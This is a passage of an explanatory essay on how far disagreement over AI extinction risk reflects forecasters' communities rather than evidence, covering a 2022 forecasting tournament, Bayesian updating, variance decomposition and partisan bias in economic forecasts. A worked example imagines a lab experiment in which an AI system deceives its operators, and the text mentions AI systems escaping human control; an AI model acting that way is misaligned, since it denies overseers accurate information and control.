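# How much disagreement about AI risk follows schools of thought and how much follows evidence

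## What does it mean to say that a forecast follows a school rather than evidence?

Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a disaster for all of humanity vary widely, partly according to the communities that forecasters belong to. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a contest that scores people on the accuracy of their probabilities for defined events, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, gave 0.38%. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, according to Scott Alexander's review of the tournament, *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither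 materially changed the other's views.

AI experts and generalists may disagree about AI risk because the experts know things the generalists don't, or because each community has a standard view that its members pick up along with its jargon. To tell these explanations apart, we need to define each community without referring to its members' forecasts, and to specify how evidence should change a probability.

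### The forecasters, and why nobody can score them yet

The word "expert" can cover AI researchers, AI safety researchers and economists. AI researchers build and study machine-learning systems. AI safety researchers, a much smaller group, study how such systems might do serious harm or escape human control, and how to prevent it. Economists come to the subject having studied how earlier technologies affected output and jobs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many respondents who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic safety concepts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the tournament participants he dealt with, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169.

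The name "superforecaster" comes from a contest that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the selection. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi's departure from office before 2012, and the researchers graded them with the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability of each outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it occurs and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not.

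After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. In the second year these teams beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if luck had produced their first-year scores. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) note in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that the organisers kept selecting the most accurate 2% in each tournament year.

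That record is real, but it covers only short questions. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. For risks to human survival, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow and that it is difficult to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

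Waiting until 2100 would hardly help either. If humanity is extinct by then, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity is still here, the person who said 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0018 and the person who said 0.38% a score of about 0.00003, a difference much smaller than the effect of one ordinary mistake about an election.

### A definition that does not contain the answer

A school is a group of people who share training, method or ideology, and whose membership an outsider can establish without looking at their forecasts on the question at hand. The last condition prevents circular reasoning. If someone sorts forecasters into "worried" and "unworried" by their forecasts, the worried group will have a higher average estimate, just as the top half of any list of random numbers has a higher average than the bottom half. Sorting by forecast can still help researchers find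 out what else worried people believe, but it cannot explain why they are worried.

Sociologists and historians of science usually define a scientific community by shared beliefs, values and practices, as Shaffer (2008) observes in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*. This definition makes it easy to reason in a circle, because if a belief about AI risk is part of what makes someone a member, then members agree on it by definition. Shaffer argues that the beliefs of people in real communities often vary in important ways, and researchers can only discover that variation if they define membership by something other than the belief.

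The 2022 tournament had some usable markers. Two analysts classed applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Participants also reported whether they had ever attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended one, according to a passage of the tournament report that readers quote under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An observer can record attendance before asking for any probabilities.

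Other labels are harder to separate from forecasts of AI risk. Superforecaster status depends on forecasts, but on other questions whose outcomes are known, so it can be assigned without knowing what someone predicts about AI risk. The label "AI safety researcher" is also formally independent of a person's forecast, but few people would devote their careers to a danger they thought negligible, so the forecast can be partly inferred from the job title.

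### How a starting point and evidence combine

By the usual Bayesian standard, a person who holds a probability should revise it by a fixed rule when they meet new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9. The final odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of the Bayes factor is called the weight of evidence. Good's *Weight of Evidence* states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

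Several pieces of evidence add up in the same way if they are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Two newspaper reports of the same experiment, for example, are not independent, so they don't count as two pieces of evidence.

Alan Turing, who worked with Good on wartime codebreaking, measured these weights in decibans. A weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. One deciban is a Bayes factor of about 5/4, roughly the smallest weight people can perceive. The tournament's forecasts of 3% and 0.38% are nine decibans apart, a factor of eight in the odds. Survival to 2100 would favour the lower forecast by about a tenth of a deciban.

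Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Tom, start with different probabilities of AI-caused extinction: 10% for Ruth and 0.1% for Tom. A laboratory then publishes an experiment in which an AI system deceives its operators. Both judge this result four times as likely in a world on course for extinction as in a world that is not. Ruth's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is 31%, and Tom's go from 1:999 to 4:999, which is 0.4%. Although they agree about the weight of the evidence, the gap between them has grown from about ten percentage points to about thirty. In log-odds, the gap is still about twenty decibans.

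More evidence of this kind does bring them together, but slowly. After four independent results of the same strength, Ruth is at 97% and Tom at 20%, and after eight both are above 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes general theorems showing that, under certain starting conditions, two coherent reasoners must be certain that their opinions will merge as shared evidence accumulates indefinitely. The standard objection is that this may take too long. The objection is especially serious for extinction, because the only observation that would settle the question is extinction itself.

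A second pair, Mira and Joe, both start at 1% and read about the same experiment. Mira thinks the laboratory had an 80% chance of seeing deception if AI is on a dangerous course and a 10% chance otherwise, so her Bayes factor is 8. Joe thinks the experimenters built the test to provoke deception and had an 80% chance of seeing it in either case, so his Bayes factor is 1. Mira moves to 7.5% and Joe stays at 1%.

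A single disagreement like theirs could produce the entire gap between the tournament's two medians. Two priors that differ by a factor of eight could also produce it, even if both groups agreed completely about the evidence. Nobody can tell from the final numbers which of these happened.

There is also no agreed way to choose a prior. Good gives a courtroom example: the initial probability that the accused is guilty is far smaller if one regards the accused as a random person in the world than as a random resident of the village where the crime took place. The same problem arises with AI. A forecaster who compares it to past technologies that alarmed people will start with a low estimate of the risk, while one who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species will start with a high one. One proposed remedy is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities when there is no reason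 to favour any, but the result depends on how one divides them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a square whose side measures somewhere between 1 and 4 centimetres. The chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is one third if probability is spread evenly over the possible lengths, but one fifth if it is spread evenly over the possible areas.

Some Bayesians conclude that any coherent prior is permissible, while others want stricter rules. Philosophers also dispute whether the same evidence can ever allow more than one reasonable opinion. If it can, two schools can disagree about AI without either making a mistake.

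However, a prior is only the probability a person holds before weighing a particular piece of evidence, so it need not be a prejudice. Ruth's 10% may reflect a decade of reading. Tracing a disagreement to priors therefore leaves open where those priors came from.

### Four routes from school to forecast

People may join a school because they already hold its view. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues this about the tournament, saying that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophe in general are more likely to study it and become domain experts, whereas there is no obvious reason why excessive optimists would enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. The experts' daily work would not necessarily correct their pessimism. This argument is plausible, but no measurement supports it. People may also join a school in response to evidence, for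 example if they read the case for AI risk, find it strong and change careers.

Members of different schools may instead see different information. In the 2025 survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, wrote that someone who learns about AI from news headlines would see 75 years of steady overstatement, with the goal always about 30 years off. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a staple topic, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think recent progress was hype. If different information fully explained the disagreement, sharing it should have helped. The tournament's final forecasts came after months of exchange, though participants may not have absorbed what others shared.

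Members of a school may also share priors, or standards for what counts as a good argument. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the tournament's researchers found that skeptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. Yet both groups put the probability of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. Training can also instil shared habits of reasoning. The researchers who first identified superforecasters taught some of their volunteers to begin from reference classes, meaning sets of comparable past cases. When forecasting human extinction by machine, someone with that habit will start from the fact that it has never happened before.

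Finally, members may defer to one another. Deference can be a way of following evidence, because another competent person's opinion can itself be evidence. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of disagreement gives the example of a forensic expert whose conclusion that the traces point to the defendant is further evidence for a jury that has already heard what the traces are. Similarly, after seeing the tournament's results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% out of respect for the forecasters, although he found their arguments weak. In Turing's units, he gave the combined opinion of both groups a weight of two to three decibans.

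Deference makes it misleading to count how many forecasters agree. If forty people copy one careful forecaster, their forty matching forecasts reflect one person's work. Mellers and colleagues describe a milder version of this effect among forecasters who share information. When forecasters draw on separate sources, the average of their forecasts understates what they collectively know, and researchers can improve it by moving it further from 50%, for instance from 70% to 90%. Teams of superforecasters didn't need this adjustment, because they had shared so much information that their knowledge overlapped. Agreement within such a team is therefore weaker confirmation than the same agreement among forecasters who used separate sources.

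Any of these routes can lead to a true belief. In 1919 astronomers found that starlight bent near the sun as Einstein's theory required, and physicists took this as important confirmation. A pollster who asked physicists and shopkeepers a few years later whether the sun bends starlight would have found that profession predicted the answer very well. The physicists' opinion followed their school, but the school had based its opinion on an observation. A later student who trusted a teacher about the result would also have been right, without having weighed the evidence.

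If members of a school make similar forecasts, those forecasts may still follow evidence. That depends on what the members would have forecast if the evidence had been different. Physicists would have had less confidence in Einstein's theory of gravity if starlight had not bent near the sun. A forecast of AI catastrophe follows a school rather than evidence to the extent that the school's members would have given much the same probability whatever the experiments had found.

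## How can the share of disagreement that runs between groups be measured?

Before we can explain why members of a school make similar forecasts, we need to measure how similar the forecasts are. We can do this with variance, the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, because it splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. Medians alone are not enough, because AI experts with a median of 3% and superforecasters with a median of 0.38% could form two tight, separate clusters or be spread so widely that they mostly overlap.

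### Splitting the variance

Let Y be a forecast and G the group the forecaster belongs to. The law of total variance is:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

E[Y | G] is the average forecast in a group, so the first term is the variance of the group averages. The second term is the average of the variances within the groups. Both terms weight each group by its size. The between-group share is the first term as a fraction of the total:

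between-group share = Var(E[Y | G]) / Var(Y)

The share of disagreement that runs between groups is 0 if every group has the same average forecast, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same forecast.

Suppose two equally large groups estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A researcher takes the base-ten logarithm of each answer, so 1% becomes −2 and 0.1% becomes −3. One group averages −2 and the other −3, a tenfold difference. Within each group the standard deviation is 1, or one order of magnitude, so the variance is also 1. Each group's average is 0.5 away from the overall average of −2.5, so the variance of the averages is 0.5² = 0.25. The total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the between-group share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

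So a tenfold gap between the averages leaves four fifths of the variance inside the groups. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve in each group, two random members of the same group differ by 1.13 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 13. A random member of the group with the lower average gives a higher estimate than a random member of the other group about one time in four. With the same spread inside the groups, the averages would have to differ a hundredfold for the between-group share of the variance to reach 50%.

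### Percentage points or log-odds

The same answers can produce very different shares on different scales. Suppose four forecasters from one school answer 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and four from another answer 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. In percentage points, the between-group share is 25%, because the answer of 80% is far from the others and accounts for most of the variance. In log-odds, the share is 62%.

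The choice between percentage points and ratios also affects which disagreements look large. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead researcher says the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100) was 12% among AI experts and 2% among superforecasters. The two groups were much further apart on catastrophe than on extinction in percentage points (10 against 2.6), but slightly closer as a ratio (a factor of 6 against 8).

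Karger thinks the right scale depends on the purpose. Ratios matter to someone who multiplies a probability by the damage a disaster would do, while percentage points matter to someone who wants to keep the risk below, say, 5%. Log-odds are the natural choice for asking whether forecasts follow evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. But they give great weight to differences between tiny probabilities. On a log-odds scale, one in a million and one in a billion are about as far apart as 0.1% and 50%. Karger notes that there is hardly any research on whether people can tell such small probabilities apart.

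Answers of exactly zero cause a further problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted seven zeros among the tournament's 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Grilo left them out of the averages, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival and that the forecasters presumably meant an astronomically low risk. But because six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, leaving them out raises that group's average and narrows the gap between the groups.

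Replacing the zeros with a small number also changes the result, and the size of the change depends on the number chosen. Suppose 6% of the lower group in the first example answered zero and the rest answered as before. If a researcher drops the zeros, the between-group share stays at 20%. Replacing each zero with one in a million raises the share to 22%, but using one in a quadrillion lowers it to 13%, because the replacements then add more to the spread within the group than to the gap between the groups.

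Replacing each forecast with its rank among all the forecasts avoids both problems. The ranks are the same in percentage points and log-odds, and a forecast of zero gets the lowest rank. For the eight forecasters above, the between-group share of the variance in ranks is 68%. But ranks don't show how far apart two neighbouring forecasts are.

### Who is in the sample

If the two groups in the first example made up 90% and 10% of the sample instead of half each, the share would fall from 20% to 8%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The between-group share therefore depends on the mix of people sampled. Shares from two surveys are comparable only if both sampled the same groups in similar proportions, or if someone has reweighted the answers to match.

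Who agrees to take part also affects the measured gap. Karger told 80,000 Hours that three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and didn't expect to enjoy forecasting them. The most worried experts may also have stayed away to spend the time reducing the risks. Either absence would have made the gap in the tournament smaller than the gap between all superforecasters and all experts. Karger was less concerned about the missing experts, because the experts who took part gave estimates similar to those in earlier surveys.

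Selection could also have widened the gap. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and therefore to arguments for extinction risk.

The distortion is much larger when researchers choose people for their views. Imagine-free arithmetic shows this even for a population that has no schools, where the logarithms of the forecasts follow a single bell curve. Splitting that population at the median gives a between-group share of 64%, and keeping only the top and bottom tenths gives 95%. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with high or low estimates of AI risk for its 2023 adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. A between-group share from such a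 sample would mostly reflect how the participants were chosen.

Small samples inflate the share too. Even if groups have the same average in the wider population, their averages in a sample will differ by chance. With k groups and n people, chance alone produces a share of about (k − 1)/(n − 1) on average. For 22 people, that is 5% with two groups and 24% with six. A researcher who splits forecasters into smaller and smaller schools will therefore seem to explain more of their disagreement, reaching 100% when every person is a separate school.

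### Uncertainty and noise

Some forecasters give a range of outcomes instead of a single number. The total variance then has a third part, each forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose four people forecast economic growth in 2050. Two from one school expect 2% and 3%, and two from another expect 3% and 4%. Each forecast has a standard deviation of two percentage points, which is a variance of 4. Differences between members of the same school add 0.25, and the difference between the schools adds 0.25, for a total of 4.5.

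The schools therefore account for about 6% of the total variance but half of the disagreement among the four people. The figures differ because the first is a share of all the uncertainty about growth, while the second is a share of only the differences between people's central forecasts. Researchers who have split forecasts of AI's economic effects in this way report both kinds of variance, and readers have to check which total a percentage refers to.

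People may also give different numbers when asked the same question twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. This noise adds to the variance within groups, so the measured between-group share is too low. If half of the within-group variance in the first example were noise, the between-group share of real disagreement would be 0.25/0.75, or 33%, instead of 20%.

Asking people the same questions twice can show how noisy their answers are. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, ran seven surveys with 1,147 people and gave each person the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys. The second time, they swapped the formats, asking for probabilities where they had asked for quantities and vice versa, so a changed answer could reflect the new format as well as noise. For questions about extinction, the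 format alone may have a very large effect.

### The same people, a million times less worried

The tournament's researchers also surveyed several hundred members of the public. When they asked for percentages, the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the answers from the tournament. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the first thought was that the team could have asked random people on the internet instead of experts.

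The researchers then gave the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), and asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is almost six orders of magnitude below 2%. In log-odds, that gap is more than six times the gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters.

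The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. The examples clearly had some effect, because when the team removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They apparently wanted to express "extremely unlikely" and relied on the list for a number.

At the time of the interview, the team had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to converting between odds and percentages. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times smaller than it was on the public and still shift a forecast by a factor of several hundred.

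### Whether such numbers can be compared at all

Some critics think these probability estimates are not worth decomposing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to point to a good forecasting record on other questions, but they doubt that any record could be long enough.

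They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a number below 1%. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better under the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. So someone who overestimates the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold can have an excellent record.

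Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, is 4/6. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen, but you wouldn't be showing that half the die is unknown.

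Lohn applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) at 25% and the skeptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn calculates a probability as the evidence for an event divided by the total evidence for and against it. Both groups could then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The skeptical group would reach 0.1% by assigning 0.4995 to the evidence against catastrophe and 0.5 to ignorance, and the concerned group would reach 25% by assigning 0.0015 and 0.998. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much remains unknown.

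This is only a mathematical possibility. Based on the arguments the two groups gave, Lohn expects that their Beliefs would differ too, and acknowledges that Belief is also hard to elicit accurately. But the example shows that we can't identify which part of the case the groups disagree about from the share of disagreement in their probabilities that lies between groups.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that critics also make forecasts when they call a risk "negligible", and that readers interpret such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the tournament's numbers partly because repeating the tournament might produce different ones. Hickman replies that forecasts should change as the world changes. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade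 Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in policy but not to studying them, and measuring the between-group share of disagreement doesn't require anyone's forecast to be accurate. If a question's format lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount, neither the gap between group averages nor the between-group share changes. A shift as large as the public's would take the AI experts from 3% to about 1 in 20 million and the superforecasters from 0.38% to about 1 in 165 million, but the two groups would still differ by a factor of eight.

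This reply works only if the instability is common to all groups, and nobody has shown that it is. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement imagined that the odds format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. Both groups would then be at about 3 or 4 in a million, and the gap would have disappeared. A gap could also arise without any difference in evidence if members of one school habitually never went below 1%, and no track record of realistic length would expose that habit. Randomly assigning experts and superforecasters to answer the same question in one format or the other would show whether the format affects both groups equally.

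### From a share to a cause

Even without these problems, a between-group share only measures correlation. A share of 20% means that guessing each person's forecast from their group's average gives a mean squared error 20% smaller than guessing the overall average for everyone. It doesn't mean that moving someone to another group would change their forecast. People may join a group because they already hold its views, much as people go to hospital because they are already sick.

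Random assignment would give the clearest evidence that a school of thought itself affects people's views. If a course in AI safety had twice as many applicants as places, the organisers could draw lots for the places and ask all the applicants for forecasts a year later. The winners and losers would be alike on average except for the offer of a place, so a difference between their forecasts would be an effect of that offer. The comparison would have to include winners who never attended, because those who attended might already have been the most worried.

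Researchers can follow people who change groups, although they can't assign careers at random. Comparing a person's forecasts before and after a move controls for stable traits such as temperament. The main difficulty is that people may move because they have changed their minds. If an economist's estimate of AI risk rises in March and the economist joins an AI safety organisation in June, the organisation didn't cause the rise. Moves made for unrelated reasons, such as the closure of a laboratory, are more informative.

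Forecasts recorded before people join a school would show how much of the gap existed beforehand. Suppose first-year students who later go into AI safety give an average forecast of 5%, and their classmates give 0.5%. Ten years later the averages are 10% and 0.5%. In log-odds, about three quarters of the later gap existed before anyone had joined, so membership can't have caused that part. The remaining quarter could be an effect of membership, or the students who went into AI safety might have become more worried anyway.

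None of these designs separates evidence from social influence, because a school supplies its members with both. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a third group to the lottery. One group would study the course's reading list alone, another would study the same list and discuss it with committed members of the school, and the last would do neither. If those who studied alone changed their views as much as those who also discussed the list, the reading would account for the change.

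## Do economic forecasts cluster by school or party?

Economists find out within months whether their growth forecasts were right, so we can check which of two disagreeing groups was more accurate. The most direct evidence comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of professional forecasters, which, unlike most such surveys, publishes their names. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) used the names to find out which party the forecasters supported. Under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, relative to Democratic-affiliated ones. The Republican-affiliated forecasters were also less accurate in those years.

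*Even professional economists can't escape political bias* (Lakdawala, 2025) reports that the researchers used political donations, voter registration and work for partisan groups to identify the party affiliations of 122 forecasters out of more than 300. Anyone can look up these records without seeing a forecast, so party meets the definition of a school.

The 122 forecasters may, however, be more partisan than their colleagues. In a 2023 version of the study, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues had usable matches for 111 of 233 forecasters. They counted donors as partisan only if more than 80% of their donations went to one party, and they left out people who had switched registration or given to both sides. The matched and unmatched forecasters made broadly similar growth predictions, but the party gap in the whole profession could still be smaller than the gap among economists with a public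 record of partisanship.

### What happens when the presidency changes hands

Republican and Democratic economists may differ in other ways too, such as where they work or how cheerful they are. Elections help to separate party from these traits, because a new president changes the party in power while the forecasters keep their employers and temperaments. The 2023 version gives average forecasts of annual growth, in per cent, made two quarters ahead between 1986 and April 2023:

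| President | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 2.60 | 2.64 | 0.04 |
| Republican | 2.68 | 3.11 | 0.44 |

The gap was 0.40 points wider under Republican presidents, with a standard error of 0.11. When Kay and colleagues compared each forecaster only with their own forecasts at other times, the estimate was 0.45. It stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 whichever president they left out, and fell to 0.30 when they trimmed the most extreme forecasts.

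Democratic forecasters were not the more optimistic group under Clinton, Obama and Biden, as they would have been if forecasters were simply loyal to their party. Lakdawala and colleagues traced the gap to tax policy. They used Google search data to measure when tax cuts were in the news and found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic at those times. In a statement from Wake Forest University, Lakdawala says the evidence suggests that Republican economists "genuinely believe" tax cuts do more for growth than Democratic economists think.

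Academic economists seem to divide over taxes in a similar way. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) inferred economists' ideology from their writing and compared it with the estimates in their research, including how strongly top incomes respond to tax rates. According to Columbia Business School, the optimal top tax rate is 77% using the most left-wing economist's estimate and 60% using the most right-wing one's. The researchers could not rule out every other explanation for the link, and ideology inferred from writing is harder to separate from an economist's conclusions than voter registration is.

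A gap of 0.44 points between the parties is large compared with average growth, but it needn't account for much of the disagreement among forecasters. If each party has the same number of forecasters and forecasts within each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, party accounts for about 5% of the variance. If the standard deviation is half a point, party accounts for about 16%.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Under Republican presidents, the average Republican forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points and the average Democratic forecast by 2.96, a small difference compared with either group's error. All four US recessions in the period also began under Republican presidents. More optimistic forecasters would therefore have tended to make larger errors in those years, whether their optimism came from partisanship or from sound reasoning followed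 by bad luck, and the period includes too few presidencies to distinguish the two.

### Why growth and not inflation

Kay and colleagues found no party gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They explain this with a model in which each forecaster combines a prior range of plausible growth rates with a noisy signal.

Suppose a forecaster's prior for growth is a bell curve with mean m and variance P. New data provide a signal s, which equals true growth plus a random error with variance S. Bayes' rule weights the prior mean and the signal by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The forecast is therefore:

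forecast = w × m + (1 − w) × s

where w, the weight on the prior, is:

w = (1/P) / (1/P + 1/S) = S / (S + P)

With a prior variance of 1, the prior's weight, w, is 0.5 when the signal variance is 1 and 0.9 when it is 9. In this example, a Republican starts from 3% growth, a Democrat starts from 2.5%, and both receive a signal of 2%. If the signal variance is 1, they forecast 2.5% and 2.25%, a gap of 0.25 points. If it is 9, they forecast 2.9% and 2.45%, a gap of 0.45 points. The signal affects both forecasts equally, so the gap between them is w times the gap between the priors.

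Noisy data can raise the between-group share as well. Suppose everyone in a party has the same prior but each forecaster sees a separate signal. Forecasts within a party then differ only because of signal errors, and their variance is (1 − w)² × S, where w is the weight on the prior and S is the signal variance. Because forecasters mostly ignore a very noisy signal, the within-party variance falls from 0.25 when S is 1 to 0.09 when S is 9. The between-group share in the example rises from 6% to 36%.

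More data reduce the prior's weight. The average of nine independent signals, each with a variance of 9, has a variance of 1, which brings the prior's weight back to 0.5. With 81 such signals, the weight falls to 0.1. Schools should therefore matter most where the data are least informative, and human extinction is an extreme case. But noise can't create a gap between groups with the same priors. The model also takes the priors as given, so it doesn't explain why Republicans and Democrats started with different views of tax cuts.

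Kay and colleagues mention another possible reason the gap appears only in growth forecasts: forecasters may think politicians affect growth more than they affect inflation or interest rates. The data are inconclusive. If noise is the reason, the gap should be wider for more distant quarters, which are harder to forecast. It was 0.33 points one quarter ahead and 0.46 two quarters ahead, but it didn't widen further at three quarters. A gap should also appear in inflation forecasts when inflation becomes hard to predict. Republican forecasters predicted higher inflation than Democrats as prices rose faster under Biden, but this may be partly because they believed his policies were inflationary.

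Households show a similar contrast. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), which uses surveys spanning twelve US presidential elections since 1980, reports that people's expectations for the national economy reverse sharply along party lines when the presidency changes hands, but their expectations for their own finances and risk of losing their job do not. The model fits this pattern well because people get much clearer signals about their own pay than about GDP.

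Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove partisan bias. If a survey has equal numbers from each party and only the Republicans are too optimistic, by 0.4 points, the average is still 0.2 points too high.

### Keynesians, monetarists and accuracy

Economists also belong to schools of economic theory. Keynesians attribute recessions mainly to a shortfall in spending, which governments can make up, while monetarists put more weight on the money supply. In *Forecaster ideology, forecasting technique, and the accuracy of economic forecasts*, Batchelor and Dua (1990) examined whether such differences affected forecasters' accuracy. They found no strong effect of either theory or technique, according to *Theories, techniques and the formation of German business cycle forecasts* (Döpke, Fritsche and Waldhof, 2017). Ashiya found no such link in Japan either.

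Döpke and colleagues then surveyed 82 forecasters of the German economy from 37 institutions. They too found no stable relationship between a forecaster's preferred theories or methods and the accuracy of their forecasts.

Schools can be equally accurate and still make different forecasts. If growth is 2%, a Keynesian who forecast 2.5% and a monetarist who forecast 1.5% are equally wrong. These studies therefore can't show how much forecasts clustered by theory. They do suggest that no school had evidence, or a way of interpreting it, that made its forecasts much better than the others'.

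Theory may also have had little influence on the forecasts. The German forecasters relied heavily on leading indicators, intuition and step-by-step estimates of the national accounts, and much less on the models academic economists currently favour. They also reported leaning towards the consensus, especially those in public institutions, so some of their agreement comes from deference.

Other forecasters have reasons to stand out. Kay and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Laster and colleagues found that forecasters whose wages depend most on publicity deviate most from the consensus. Forecasts can therefore cluster by type of employer even when the economists share the same theory and data.

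### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

The prior-and-signal model assumes that a school's beliefs do not affect its signal. But economists and other social scientists choose how to analyse data, and their existing beliefs may influence those choices. If each school biases its signal in its own direction, then as more data reduces the prior's weight towards zero, the gap between the schools shrinks only to the difference between their biased signals.

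Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for this kind of tilt in an experiment that Breznau had run with two other colleagues. The organisers gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same data and asked them to test the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then ran their own analyses. They produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

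The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. These raw differences are small, but 11.9% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams.

When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. That gap is about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates.

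Five modelling choices carried much of the gap:

- whether to combine answers about jobs, health and other programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey as well as earlier ones

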